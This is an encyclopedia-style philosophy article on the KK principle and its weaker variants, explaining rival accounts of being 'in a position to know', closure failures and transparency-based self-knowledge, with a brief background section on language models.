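# Weak KK Principles: Knowing Something and Being in a Position to Know That One Knows It

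## What does the KK principle say, and which weaker principles have been put in its place?

The KK principle is the thesis in epistemology that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. If Maria knows that the last train leaves at eleven, then she knows that she knows it. The name comes from logic, where "K" abbreviates "one knows that". Das and Salow note in *Transparency and the KK Principle* that Jaakko Hintikka, who argued for the principle in 1962 in one of the first systems of epistemic logic, took Plato, Aristotle, Augustine, Aquinas and Spinoza to have held it before him. The principle is now much less well regarded. In *KK, Knowledge, Knowability*, San attributes this largely to an argument Timothy Williamson published in 2000, based on the limits of our ability to tell similar things apart. Several philosophers have since tried to rescue the principle, and some of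 them defend a weaker claim, either that someone who knows something is in a position to know that she knows it, or that it is at least possible for her to know this.

Views on KK are connected to a wider disagreement between internalists and externalists about what knowledge is. Internalists hold that whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, such as having good reasons, is something the believer can find by introspection and reflection. Externalists hold that she may not be able to find it this way. Internalists tend to favor KK, since on their view someone who knows can reflect and find that she does. Reliabilists, who are externalists, hold that knowledge is roughly true belief that comes from a reliable process. They have no special reason to expect KK to hold, because a person may know nothing about the process behind her belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK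 (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* adds that some internalists reject KK and some externalists could accept it.

### The principle in symbols

In logical notation the principle is Kp → KKp, where p is any proposition, such as that it is raining, and the arrow means "if … then". We can call this version "occurrent KK" to distinguish it from the weaker principles. "Occurrent" means only that the knower already has the second-order knowledge, the knowledge that they know, even if they are not thinking about it.

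Knowledge, unlike belief, is factive, which means that one can know only what is true (Kp → p). K is also an operator, so adding it to the front of a sentence makes a new sentence, which can take another K, so that p gives Kp, then KKp, then KKKp. Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, say that someone "100-knows" p when p with a hundred Ks in front of it is true. Occurrent KK applies to every proposition, including Kp, so it implies that anyone who knows that she has hands 100-knows it.

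Logicians usually explain K using possible worlds, which are ways things might be. One knows p when p is true in every world one cannot rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example. Zoe has acute hearing but cannot see into the yard. The yard has a hen that clucks all the time. It has no dog, but if it did, the dog would never bark. So Zoe cannot rule out two worlds, the actual one with only a hen and another with a hen and a dog. She knows that there is a hen because both worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog, since only one of them does.

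By the same test, she knows that she knows about the hen if she knows about it in each of the two worlds. In the world with the dog, she would hear exactly what she hears now, and the same two worlds would be the only ones she couldn't rule out. She therefore knows about the hen in both worlds, so KKp is true of her as well as Kp.

This result depends on which worlds Zoe can tell apart. Suppose instead that there are three worlds, A, B and C, and that p is true in A and B but false in C. In A, Zoe can rule out C but not B. In B, she cannot rule out C. So she knows p in A but not in B. Since she cannot rule out B when she is in A, she does not know there that she knows p, and occurrent KK fails. Occurrent KK is valid in exactly the models that are transitive, meaning that for any three worlds, if she cannot rule out the second from the first, and cannot rule out the third from the second,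 then she cannot rule out the third from the first. The margin-for-error arguments against KK start from cases in which real knowers seem not to meet this condition.

Unlike real people, the agents in these models know every logical consequence of what they know, and the standard versions cannot represent a proposition that someone has never considered. The most ordinary objections to occurrent KK therefore do not arise in them.

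### Why ask for less?

One complaint about occurrent KK is that, if knowing something requires believing it, anyone who knows p must already believe that she knows p. Das and Salow find this implausible on many conceptions of belief, and give this as their reason for preferring a weaker principle. Repeated applications of occurrent KK would also require her to believe that she knows that she knows p, and so on without end.

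A defender of occurrent KK could reply that believing something may take no more than a disposition to agree if the question comes up. In that sense everyone already believes endlessly many things, such as that 1,001 is more than 1,000, that 1,002 is more than 1,001, and so on. This makes the infinity of beliefs less of a problem. But the reply works less well for someone who would hesitate if asked whether she knows, or who would lose track around the fifth "knows that".

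Knowers who lack the concept of knowledge also pose a problem for occurrent KK. Suppose that a two-year-old who knows that the biscuits are in the cupboard does not yet have the concept of knowing. She cannot think that she knows where the biscuits are, so she does not know that she knows it. Occurrent KK implies that anyone who does not know that they know p does not know p (¬KKp → ¬Kp). It would follow that the child does not know where the biscuits are, and that a dog does not know where its bowl is. It seems much more likely that occurrent KK is wrong.

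Hintikka avoided this by restricting the principle to a very strong concept of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his reasoning as follows. Knowledge in this strong sense requires conclusive evidence. Evidence for p is conclusive if, once one has it, no further inquiry could give one a reason to stop believing p. Suppose that someone's evidence for p leaves open that she does not know p. Further inquiry could then reveal that she does not know p, which would give her a reason to stop believing it, since one should not believe what one does not know. So her evidence was not conclusive. Conclusive evidence for p must therefore rule out that one does not know p, so it allows one to know that one knows p.

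On this view the toddler and the dog know things in the everyday sense, but the principle concerns only the strong sense, which sets a standard that looks unrealistically high. Hintikka did not recommend the strong sense either, because he thought that philosophers and scientists should avoid a concept of knowledge on which knowing something makes further inquiry pointless. His argument may well be sound, but it does not show that the principle holds for everyday knowledge.

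### The weaker principles

The other option is to keep the everyday concept of knowledge and require less of the person who has it. Philosophers have done this in several ways. In the table, P stands for "one is in a position to know that" and the diamond ◇ for "it is possible that".

| Principle | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrent KK | If one knows that p, one knows that one knows it. | Kp → KKp |
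| Positional KK | If one knows that p, one is in a position to know that one knows it. | Kp → PKp |
| Positional iteration | If one is in a position to know that p, one is in a position to know that one is in that position. | Pp → PPp |
| Possible KK | If one knows that p, it is possible that one knows that one knows it. | Kp → ◇KKp |

Philosophers disagree about what it is to be in a position to know something. As a first approximation, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that one is in a position to know p if one would know p upon believing it, without any change in one's evidence or reliability. For now we need only assume that being in a position to know p, like knowing p, requires that p be true, and that anyone who knows p is in a position to know it, though someone can be in a position to know p without yet knowing it.

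Suppose Ruth knows that her friend Tom lives at 14 Mill Lane but has never considered whether she knows it. If occurrent KK is true, she already knows that she knows Tom's address.

Positional KK requires only that Ruth be in a position to know that she knows Tom's address. Das and Salow describe someone who is about to go on holiday and wonders whether to take an address book for the postcards. He recalls where each of his friends lives and concludes that he knows all the addresses and can leave the book at home. Ruth could do the same for Tom. Until she does, she may have no belief about whether she knows his address, but that is not a counterexample to positional KK.

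Positional iteration also applies to Ruth. She knows the address, so she is in a position to know it, and the principle implies that she is in a position to know that she is in that position. Unlike positional KK, it also applies to people who are in a position to know something but do not know it. Ruth's brother knows that Tom lives above the bakery and that the bakery is at 14 Mill Lane, but he has never put the two together. He does not know Tom's address, so positional KK does not apply, but he is plausibly in a position to know the address. If he is, positional iteration implies that he is also in a position to know that he is in that position.

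Possible KK requires only that there be some possibility in which Ruth knows that she knows that Tom lives at 14 Mill Lane. The strength of this requirement depends on the kind of possibility, and San considers several. If "possible" means that things could have been that way, however remote the circumstances, the requirement is weak. Knowledge is factive, so in the imagined circumstances Tom must still live at 14 Mill Lane and Ruth must still know it. Everything else can change, including how she found out and how much she reflects on what she knows. If "possible" means "for all one knows", the principle is that Ruth cannot rule out that she knows that she knows. If it means "at some later time", the principle is plainly false, since Ruth might die tonight without ever having thought about whether she knows.

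These principles deal well with the complaint about belief that helped drive people away from occurrent KK, because one can be in a position to know something without having formed a belief about it. The toddler is a harder case. If she lacks the concept of knowledge, it is odd to say that she is in a position to know that she knows where the biscuits are, and Das and Salow accept that positional KK needs a qualification for such cases. They point out that the same qualification is needed for the far less controversial principle that someone who knows p is normally in a position to know the obvious logical consequences of p, since she may lack a concept that a consequence involves. Conor McHugh, another defender of positional KK, claims that it holds only under certain normal conditions. Possible KK needs no such qualification as long as remote possibilities count, since the child could have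 had the concept, though it is less clear whether the dog could have.

Occurrent KK implies positional KK, because whoever knows something is in a position to know it. It also implies possible KK, at least where "possible" means that things could have been so, because whatever is actual is possible. Positional KK falls between occurrent and possible KK in strength only if being in a position to know something implies that it is possible to know it, and San reports that philosophers disagree about this.

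Positional iteration does not fit on this scale, because neither it nor positional KK follows from the other by logic alone. Positional iteration does not follow from positional KK because it applies to the brother, whereas positional KK does not. Ruth's case shows why positional KK does not follow from positional iteration. Positional iteration puts her in a position to know that she is in a position to know Tom's address, whereas positional KK puts her in a position to know that she actually knows it. If knowledge requires belief, only the second involves her already believing that Tom lives there.

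The difference disappears for an idealised thinker. In *Abominable KK Failures*, Dorst imagines Kim, who has thought through the relevant questions so carefully that she knows everything she is in a position to know about them, and knows this about herself. For Kim, K and P coincide, so occurrent KK, positional KK and positional iteration are equivalent. This makes arguments easier to build, but it also makes it easy to forget which principle an argument was about.

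Different authors use the same name for different principles. San uses "weak KK" for possible KK, while Goldstein and Hawthorne use it for positional iteration. They reject both positional iteration and positional KK, but treat them as separate principles. Das and Salow use plain "KK" for positional KK, and Dorst uses it for positional iteration. A reader who learns that someone has refuted weak KK therefore can't tell which principle was refuted without checking the formula.

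### Language models

A language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is in a given text. Engineers train it by adjusting a vast number of numerical settings until its predictions fit a large body of text. To answer a prompt, which is the text a user gives it, the program picks a next piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves chance, so the same prompt can lead to different answers, and researchers often sample many of them to see how far they agree. They can also calculate the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. Further training changes the settings and therefore the answers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, to detect information such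 as whether a statement is true. It is disputed whether language models know anything. Asking whether a model is in a position to know that it knows something means assuming, for the sake of argument, that it sometimes knows things.

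## What is it to be in a position to know something?

Positional KK and positional iteration both use the phrase "in a position to know", and philosophers disagree about what it means. Kearl and Willard-Kyle, in *Epistemic cans*, trace the phrase to Ernest Sosa, who used it in 1974 to explain what it is for something to be evident. It became common in epistemology after Timothy Williamson used it in *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000). Philosophers now use it in theories of what evidence a person has, what she may assert, and what she has justification to believe, even if she doesn't believe it.

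Kearl and Willard-Kyle test the rival accounts by asking whether a man called Albert is in a position to know that it is raining. Albert is at home, awake and of sound mind, sitting in a study with no windows, and it is raining outside. He only has to get up and look to find out, but from his chair he can't see or hear any evidence of the weather.

### Facts that are open to view

Williamson describes being in a position to know something without defining it, in a passage that Heylen quotes in *Being in a position to know and closure*. The person must be physically and psychologically capable of knowing the fact, and there must be no obstacle in her way. The fact must be "open to one's view, unhidden, even if one does not yet see it". Williamson adds a condition we can use as a test. If someone is in a position to know p, and she has done what she is in a position to do to decide whether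 p is true, then she knows p.

Suppose that a cup is in plain view on Albert's desk, but he is too absorbed in a book to notice it. To decide whether a cup is there, he only has to pay attention, and once he has done so he will know. In the case of the rain, the test gives no answer until we decide whether Albert is in a position to go to a window. If he is, he only has to take a short walk to find out whether it is raining. If he may only think about what he can already see, hear and remember, he could do all of that and still not know.

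Philosophers who start from Williamson's passage disagree about this. Rosenkranz, in *The Structure of Justification*, considers someone who has beer in the fridge and does not yet know it. She could easily open the door, but in his view the beer is still hidden from her, so she is not in a position to know it is there. Heylen thinks he is clearly in a position to know whether the number of books in his office is even, though he has never counted them, because he could walk over to the shelves and count. It is hard to see a difference between the two cases that would make both philosophers right.

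Rosenkranz also offers a rough account of his own, on which being in a position to know p is like knowing p, except that one need only be physically and psychologically capable of believing p.

### What one would know if one believed it

A simpler proposal doesn't mention obstacles. On this proposal, which Kearl and Willard-Kyle call the simple counterfactual view, one is in a position to know p just in case, if one believed p, one would thereby know p.

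On this account, whether Albert is in a position to know that it is raining depends on how he would come to believe it. If he would be guessing, his belief would not be knowledge, so he is not in a position to know. If he would form the belief only after going to look, he would know, so he is in a position to know. Goldstein and Hawthorne's version requires his evidence and reliability to stay the same, which rules out going to look.

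Kearl and Willard-Kyle object to the simple counterfactual view with the case of John, who cannot bear to think ill of his son Luke. A security camera filmed Luke vandalising school property, but John does everything he can to explain the footage away. To apply the view, we have to work out what would be true if John believed that Luke was guilty. Philosophers usually do this by considering the possible world most like ours in which John has that belief. In that world, his love no longer blinds him and the footage is still damning, so he knows that Luke is guilty. The view therefore implies that the actual John is in a position to know it.

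But John cannot form the belief, and it is at least as natural to say that he is therefore not in a position to know. Kearl and Willard-Kyle accept that he is in a position to know in one legitimate sense. They object that the simple counterfactual view cannot account for another legitimate sense in which he is not, because on that view John's ability to believe that Luke is guilty makes no difference. Requiring his evidence to stay the same does not help, since he needs no new evidence.

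An old theory of ability had the same trouble. On that theory, someone can do whatever she would succeed in doing if she tried. In 1968 Keith Lehrer imagined a woman with a pathological fear of small red things, which remind her of blood. Someone offers her a bowl of red sweets. In the closest possible world in which she tries to take one, her phobia is gone and she succeeds. So the theory implies that she can take a sweet, although her phobia stops her from trying.

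### Processes that produce knowledge

Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence and the Duty to Believe*, has a reason to want people like John to count as being in a position to know. She argues that we have a duty to believe what our evidence sufficiently supports, and that our evidence consists of facts we are in a position to know. In one of her examples, a detective called Dave finds the butler's bloodstained gloves, his fingerprints on the murder weapon and his letter of confession. The butler is a close friend, and Dave cannot get himself to believe he did it. Simion thinks Dave should believe it anyway.

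On her account, someone is in a position to know a fact if she has a cognitive process whose function is to generate knowledge, and that process can easily take up the fact in cognizers of her type. The fact must meet three conditions to be easily taken up. First, it must be of a kind that cognizers of that type can process. Simion can infer from your car in the driveway that you are at home, but her three-year-old son cannot. Second, it must be within the amount that they can take in at one time, which may exclude a table at the edge of one's visual field. Third, it must be readily available in one's surroundings. We should read the newspaper on the table but not the letter under the doormat, because we cannot read everything and we can expect to find written testimony in the newspaper. Since the standard is what cognizers of Dave's type can do, his affection for the butler does not excuse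 him, and John's love for Luke would not excuse John either.

Simion would instead say that Albert is in a position to come to know that it is raining, but not in a position to know it. On her view, someone is in a position to know a fact if all that needs to happen is for their cognitive processes to take it up. If they must also open their eyes, turn around, go into another room or phone someone, they are only in a position to come to know it. The verdict about Albert rests on this distinction between knowing and coming to know. It does not follow from Simion's definition alone, because she offers that only as a sufficient condition.

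Kearl and Willard-Kyle reject the distinction between being in a position to know something and being in a position to come to know it. They argue that coming to know something is one way of knowing it, and that we would not accept a parallel distinction about actions. For example, Larry is lying on the sofa when the doorbell rings, and his mother asks him to answer the door. He could say that he is not in a position to open it, only in a position to come to open it. His mother could reasonably reply that he is in a position to open it, because he only has to get up.

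In their other argument, a woman called Giada has complicated evidence that supports p, but she will learn that p only if she attends closely to that evidence, which she is not currently doing. Even on Simion's account she is in a position to know p, since attending to evidence has the function of generating knowledge. Now suppose that a jackdaw is flying past at the blurred edge of Giada's visual field. To learn that it is there, she has to attend to that part of her visual field, which inevitably involves moving her eyes a little and squinting. She might even have to turn her head, or lean over to see past a pole. It would be strange to say that she is not in a position to know about the jackdaw because she has to move her eyes. But if moving her eyes makes no difference, it is hard to say why leaning over should, or standing up, or walking to a window.

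This does not show that attending and acting are the same, since day and night are different even though one also turns into the other by small steps. Simion could reply that there are borderline cases but that Albert's walk to the window is not one of them. But she would then probably have to give up the claim that needing to open one's eyes or turn around is already too much.

### What one can know, given certain facts

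Kearl and Willard-Kyle themselves hold that "in a position to know" means "can know", and that "can" works here as it does elsewhere. They take their theory of "can" from David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer. Lewis remarked in 1976 that he could speak Finnish and an ape could not, because he had the right sort of larynx and nervous system. He then warned his readers not to take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he could not speak Finnish. The two remarks are consistent. His speaking Finnish was compatible with the facts about his anatomy, which are the ones that matter when we compare people with apes, but not with those facts plus the fact that he had never learned the language.

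Someone is in a position to know p, relative to a set of facts F, just in case her knowing p is compatible with F. F contains the facts we hold fixed when we judge what she can know. For example, if we hold fixed only that Albert is somewhere in his house, he is in a position to know that it is raining, because he can walk to a window. He is not in a position to know this if we hold fixed his present evidence. Similarly, John is in a position to know that his son Luke is guilty if we hold fixed only John's evidence, but not if we also hold fixed his aversion to thinking ill of Luke.

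Which facts to hold fixed depends on what the speakers care about. Suppose Lewis has to choose his meal when he books a table at a restaurant in Helsinki. If he is about to start evening classes in Finnish and has months to decide, we might say he is in a position to know what the starters are. If the restaurant is waiting on the phone, we would say he is not. Kearl and Willard-Kyle admit that philosophers have not agreed on how a conversation determines which facts are relevant.

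Kearl and Willard-Kyle argue that even if, on this view, Simion and her critics are only arguing about words, an argument about which meaning to use can still be worth having. People who agree on every fact about the racehorse Secretariat may still disagree about whether he was an athlete, and the answer matters if they are voting for the Athlete of the Year. Similarly, suppose we want to use "in a position to know" to explain what John has justification to believe. Those who think that justification depends only on a person's evidence will not hold John's aversion fixed, while those who agree with Alvin Goldman that a person must have some available way of forming the belief will hold it fixed.

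This account fits how people talk better than the others do. We can naturally say that Albert is in a position to know about the rain, since he can easily get up and check, and on another occasion that he is not, since he cannot see a window from his chair. The account also covers Simion's notion, which is one of many choices about which facts to hold fixed. Its drawback is that a principle about what people are in a position to know has no definite meaning until someone specifies those facts.

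### Does the position imply that one could know?

Arguments about weak KK principles rely on inferences about being in a position to know (P), and several that look valid are not. One that seems valid is the inference from knowing p to being in a position to know p (Kp → Pp). Heylen (2020), in *Rosenkranz's Logic of Justification and unprovability*, thinks this is a conceptual truth about being in a position to know, if anything is. On Kearl and Willard-Kyle's account, it is an instance of the principle that one can do whatever one does.

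Most philosophers also accept that if one is in a position to know p, it is possible for one to know p (Pp → ◇Kp). If they are right, positional KK implies possible KK. Whether they are right depends partly on what "possible" means. Declan Smithies distinguishes an epistemic position to know, for which a good enough justification suffices, from a doxastic position to know, which also requires being able to form the belief. John has only the first. It is not possible for him to know that Luke is guilty if "possible" means "within his psychological capabilities", but there are possible worlds in which he knows it.

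In *Able to Do the Impossible*, Spencer (2016) rejects the principle behind this inference, even in the widest sense of "possible". He argues that people are sometimes able to do things that it is metaphysically impossible for them to do. In his main example, which Nguyen sets out in full in *Unable to Do the Impossible*, the universe is deterministic, so its initial conditions and laws settle everything that happens. Schools teach their final-year students a complete statement of these conditions and laws. A bright student called G misses that lesson because she has flu, and never learns the statement. Spencer judges that she is no less able to know it than her classmates, many of whom do know it. Yet it is impossible for her to know it. If she knew it, it would be true, and since it entails everything that happens, including that she never knows it, she would both know it and not know it.

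Nguyen replies that accepting Spencer's verdict has unacceptable consequences. We would have to say, for instance, that someone can know a thing that entails that she does not know it. We would also have to give up the principle that someone who can do one thing can do anything necessarily equivalent to it. G's knowing the statement and her proving that 2 is odd are both impossible, and so necessarily equivalent, but nobody thinks that she can prove that 2 is odd. As for G's resemblance to her classmates, Nguyen points out that even exact duplicates can differ in what they can do. For example, Ann cannot write an autobiography without writing about Ann's life, but her duplicate Alice can.

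Gordon (2021), in *The Poss-Ability Principle, G-Cases, and Fitch Propositions*, argues from a weaker assumption, that someone is able to know something only if it is possible for them to believe it. A perfectly rational version of G would see everything that follows from what she believes. If she believed the statement, she would also believe that she did not know it, and a perfectly rational person does not keep believing something she believes she does not know. So she cannot believe the statement and is not able to know it. Gordon concludes that the ordinary G is not able to know it either, since ignorance of what the statement entails could hardly give her that ability. This last step is less secure than the rest, because some abilities do depend on such ignorance. We can discover a theorem, for example, only because we do not already see every logical consequence.

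Hausmann (2026), in *It Is Impossible to Be Able to Do the Impossible*, also disagrees with Spencer. His example is about ability, so it bears on being in a position to know only if the two are the same. Kearl and Willard-Kyle think they are, but they explain ability as compatibility with certain facts, and nothing impossible is compatible with any facts.

### Must it be true?

Knowledge is factive, and most philosophers who write about being in a position to know assume that it is factive too (Pp → p). The obvious argument is that one can know p only if p is true. Kearl and Willard-Kyle point out that this sentence has two readings. On the first, nobody could know p while p was false, which is correct. On the second, if someone can know p, then p is true, which does not follow from the first. Similarly, nobody can win a race without running in it, but some people who could win a race have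 not run in it.

They give an example adapted from Andrew Reisner. A machine is reading Sam's mind, and in ten seconds its screen will show a number. Sam knows that the number will be 1 if Sam believes that it will be 1, and 0 otherwise. So Sam can know that the number will be 1 by believing it, and can know that it will be 0 in the same way. Sam is therefore in a position to know each claim, although one of them is false. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021), in *Being in a position to know*, also suspect that the ordinary phrase "in a position to know that p" is not factive. They suggest that it only seems factive because people who use it normally take the truth of p for granted.

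The example is not a problem if we hold the truth of p fixed, as we usually do when we ask whether someone is in a position to know p. It is not a problem for positional KK either, because that principle applies only to people who know p, so what they are supposed to be in a position to know, that they know p, is always true.

### Why one cannot simply combine what one is in a position to know

Someone can be in a position to know each of two things without being in a position to know both together. Heylen shows this with the example of the uncounted books in his office. Let e be the proposition that the number of these books is even, and suppose that e is true.

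1. Pe. He could get up and count the books.
2. P¬Ke. He knows that he has never counted them, and so knows that he does not know e. Whatever one knows, one is in a position to know.
3. P(e ∧ ¬Ke). This follows from steps 1 and 2 if being in a position to know is closed under conjunction.
4. ◇K(e ∧ ¬Ke). If one is in a position to know something, it is possible for one to know it.
5. ◇(Ke ∧ K¬Ke). Whoever knows a conjunction knows each half of it.
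6. ◇(Ke ∧ ¬Ke). Knowledge is factive, so someone who knows that he does not know e does not know e.

Step 6 is the claim that a contradiction is possible, so the argument contains an error, which Heylen attributes to step 3. The conjunction in step 3, "the number of books is even and I do not know that it is", resembles G. E. Moore's odd sentence "It is raining, but I do not believe it". Steps 4 to 6 are the core of the Church–Fitch proof, which is also relevant to possible KK.

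The result is less surprising given that Heylen would have to count the books to know e, and it would then no longer be true that he does not know e. Similarly, one can spend this evening at home and one can spend it at the theatre, but one cannot do both.

So being in a position to know is also not closed under modus ponens, the rule that takes us from q and "if q then r" to r. Heylen is in a position to know the easy tautology e → (¬Ke → (e ∧ ¬Ke)). If he were also in a position to know whatever follows by modus ponens, two uses of the rule would take him from steps 1 and 2 to step 3.

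Rosenkranz relied on both kinds of closure in a 2007 paper. His reply to Heylen, *Being in a Position to Know and Closure* (2016), accepts that they fail and gives another counterexample. A bougainvillea in full view has exactly seven blossoms. The only person there knows that a storm is about to hit, that he is alone, and that he is too uninterested ever to find out how many blossoms there are. He is in a position to know that there are seven, and also in a position to know that nobody will ever know this, but he cannot know both. The example is better than Heylen's in one respect. Someone who agrees with Rosenkranz about the beer in the fridge would deny that Heylen is in a position to know how many books he has, but the blossoms are in plain sight.

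Heylen has since defended a weaker principle that avoids these counterexamples. On this principle, if someone knows q, is in a position to know r, and would still know q if she knew r, then she is in a position to know both together. The example of the books is not a counterexample, since Heylen would stop knowing that he did not know e as soon as he knew e. The principle also poses no problem for positional KK. Ruth knows Tom's address, and if positional KK is true, she is in a position to know that she knows it. If she came to know that she knew the address, she would still know it, because knowledge is factive. So she is in a position to know both together.

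### Why one is not in a position to know every logical truth

Nobody knows all the logical truths, but it is natural to think that everyone is in a position to know them, since in principle one could work through a proof of each. The corresponding rule, which logicians call necessitation, allows one to put an operator in front of any logical truth. Here the operator is P, read as "one is in a position to know that". Rosenkranz keeps this rule as an idealisation, while Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that it fails.

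Their counterexample is the sentence "everything is as it actually is" (α), which means, more exactly, that every proposition is true if and only if it is actually true. "Actually" refers to our world even when we are talking about other possible worlds. On the usual logic of "actually", α is a logical truth. But if anything had been different, α would have been false. For example, if it had rained in London on a day that was in fact dry, the proposition that it rained there that day would have been true without being actually true.

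Now take someone who does not know α, perhaps because she has never thought about it. If she had known α, at least that much would have been different, so α would have been false and she could not have known it. It is therefore impossible for her to know α. Since being in a position to know something implies that it is possible to know it, she is not in a position to know α.

This is hard to believe. A logic student who has never considered α could surely see that it is true within a minute of reading it. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's argument depends on the principle that Spencer denies, and their example, like his, involves a truth that would have been false if the person had known it. Someone who finds it obvious that the student is in a position to know α has a reason to take Spencer more seriously.

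One could also reply that truths about what is actually so are not logical truths. This would save necessitation but not closure. Anyone can know that if p is true, then α and p are both true. Suppose someone knows this and is in a position to know p, but does not yet know p. If being in a position to know were closed under modus ponens, she would be in a position to know the conjunction of α and p. But that conjunction would also have been false if anything had been different, so it is impossible for her to know it unless she already does.

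If necessitation and closure both held, the notion of being in a position to know would be useless for weakening KK. Anyone in a position to know p would also be in a position to know the conjunction of α and p. It would then be possible for her to know that conjunction, so, by the argument above, she would already know it. If whoever knows a conjunction knows its parts, she would already know p. People would then be in a position to know only what they already knew, and positional KK would be the same as occurrent KK. Dorst stipulates something like this for Kim, his idealised thinker, but it is not true of Ruth.

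### What positional KK says on each account

Ruth only has to think about Tom's address to find out whether she knows it. This counts as attending rather than acting, so even on the narrowest accounts she may be in a position to know that she knows it. Her sister Nell is a harder case. Nell also knows the address and would write it on an envelope without hesitating, but she distrusts her memory so much that she cannot believe she knows it.

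On Williamson's description, positional KK is the claim that whenever someone knows p, the fact that she knows p is open to her view. Once she has done what she is in a position to do to decide whether she knows p, she will know that she does. Externalists have reason to doubt this strong claim. Rosenkranz refuses to assume positional iteration because, on an externalist view, what one is in a position to know may depend on one's surroundings. Nell is a counterexample to positional KK if her self-doubt counts as an obstacle. On Rosenkranz's rough account it does, because she is psychologically incapable of the belief, although he later idealises by setting such deficiencies aside.

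On the simple counterfactual view, the principle is that if someone who knows p believed that she knew it, she would thereby know that she knew it. Nell is not a counterexample. In the closest world in which she believes that she knows the address, she trusts her memory, and her memory is as good as it is in the actual world, so she plausibly knows that she knows. The principle would fail only for people who know p but whose belief that they know it would not be knowledge, for instance because it would be a lucky guess.

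On Simion's account, whether one is in a position to know that one knows p depends on whether a process that has the function of generating knowledge could easily take up that fact in cognizers of one's type. Most adults can easily tell which addresses they know, so Nell is in a position to know that she knows Tom's. A toddler may not be in a position to know that he knows where the biscuits are, since Simion puts her three-year-old son in a less sophisticated class of thinkers than adults. There may also be exceptions among adults, because Simion thinks that a mental state can be buried too deeply to access, and some knowledge may be like that.

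On Kearl and Willard-Kyle's account, positional KK is a different principle depending on which facts we hold fixed. If we hold fixed everything about Ruth as she is now, including that she has no belief about whether she knows the address, then she cannot know that she knows it, and positional KK is as demanding as occurrent KK. If we hold almost nothing fixed, positional KK is hardly more demanding than possible KK. Das and Salow's example of the man who leaves his address book at home supports a principle between these two. We hold fixed what he has learned and how well he remembers it, and let him think for a minute about whether he knows his friends' addresses.

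## Why would knowing something put one in a position to know that one knows it?

Ruth can tell whether she knows Tom's address by thinking for a moment. How she does this matters for positional KK. Das and Salow point out that if she had to study her own behaviour, or perceive her own mind through some inner sense, it would be surprising if she could always discover what she knows, because hardly anything else we learn in these ways is always discoverable. They think she does something simpler, similar to deducing an obvious consequence of what she already knows.

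### Learning about oneself by thinking about the world

The idea, which philosophers call transparency, goes back to a remark by Gareth Evans in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone asks Evans whether he thinks there is going to be a third world war, he has to think about the world rather than about himself, and consider exactly what he would consider if asked whether there will be one. In *Eyes Directed Outwards*, Conlan, Merlo and Wright quote his general claim that he answers the question whether he believes that p by doing whatever he would do to answer the question whether p.

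In *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* (2011), Gertler objects that the procedure seems to go wrong for someone who has never thought about a third world war. Such a person might weigh the evidence, become convinced that one is coming, and conclude that she believes it, although she did not believe it when the question came up. Alex Byrne replies, in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), that people need not weigh any evidence. For example, he concludes that he believes Obama was born in Hawaii just by recalling that Obama was born in Hawaii. Ruth can do the same, since she already knows where Tom lives.

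Byrne turns transparency into rules for forming beliefs. His rule for belief, BEL, is "If p, believe that you believe that p". *Knowing What I See* (Byrne 2012) adds a rule for knowledge, KNOW, which is "If p, believe that you know that p". Someone follows KNOW, in his sense, if she comes to believe that she knows p because she recognises that p. Recognising that p involves knowing it, so anyone who follows KNOW must know p, and her resulting belief that she knows p must be true.

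People can also misapply the rule. Suppose Ruth's neighbour is sure that Tom lives at number 12, reasons as Ruth does, and wrongly concludes that he knows Tom's address. Das and Salow say that someone in his situation tries to follow KNOW, meaning that he applies it to something he believes, whether or not he knows it. Applying BEL to a belief does not lead to this kind of mistake, because anyone who does so has that belief. In one of Byrne's examples, he believes that he will meet a beautiful stranger, but only because a fortune-teller said so. He can know that he believes this, even if it is false, but he cannot know that he knows it.

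The table compares BEL and KNOW with two other rules that Das and Salow discuss. In each case someone believes the premise and draws the conclusion.

| Rule | She knows the premise | The premise is true but she does not know it | The premise is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEL: If p, believe that you believe that p. | Conclusion true | Conclusion true | Conclusion true |
| KNOW: If p, believe that you know that p. | Conclusion true | Conclusion false | Conclusion false |
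| OR: If p, believe that p or q. | Conclusion true | Conclusion true | Conclusion may be false |
| DOORBELL: If the doorbell rings, believe that someone is at the door. | Conclusion may be false | Conclusion may be false | Conclusion may be false |

KNOW seems like a bad way to reason, because the fact that there is a hawk on the fence post is poor evidence that anybody knows it is there, let alone that I do. Byrne replies that reasoning from poor evidence usually leads to conclusions that are false or true only by luck, whereas someone who follows KNOW reaches conclusions that are true, and not by luck. He admits that this does not prove that these conclusions are knowledge, but he sees no reason to think they are not. We also seem to reason this way, as the man with the address book did, which helps Byrne's case.

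### The comparison with deduction

The address book example shows at most that people can sometimes learn that they know something by following KNOW. Positional KK requires that anyone who knows something be in a position to learn that they know it.

Das and Salow try to close the gap by comparing KNOW with OR. Most philosophers accept a closure principle on which anyone who knows p is in a position to know the obvious logical consequences of p. Ruth knows that Tom lives in Mill Lane, so she is in a position to know that he lives in Mill Lane or in Venice. (Heylen's uncounted books are not a counterexample to this principle, because it covers only the consequences of what someone knows, not of what she is merely in a position to know.) Like KNOW, OR never leads from knowledge to a false belief, whereas DOORBELL sometimes does, for example when a wiring fault makes the bell ring. So if being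 able to apply OR to what we know always puts us in a position to know the conclusion, it is tempting to think that being able to apply KNOW does too.

The closure principle has exceptions, however, and Das and Salow argue that positional KK has exceptions of the same three kinds.

The knower may lack a concept, as the toddler does. Das and Salow also mention Hector-Neri Castañeda's character Externus, who has no concept of himself. Similarly, a child who knows that a figure is a square cannot infer that it is a parallelogram if she has never heard of parallelograms.

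Some knowledge is of no use in reasoning. Das and Salow imagine someone who knows that a friend's phone number is 617-785-6252 but can only access this knowledge by dialling without thinking. He does not realise that he can dial it. It would be odd to say he is in a position to know that the number contains two sixes, and just as odd to say he is in a position to know that he knows the number.

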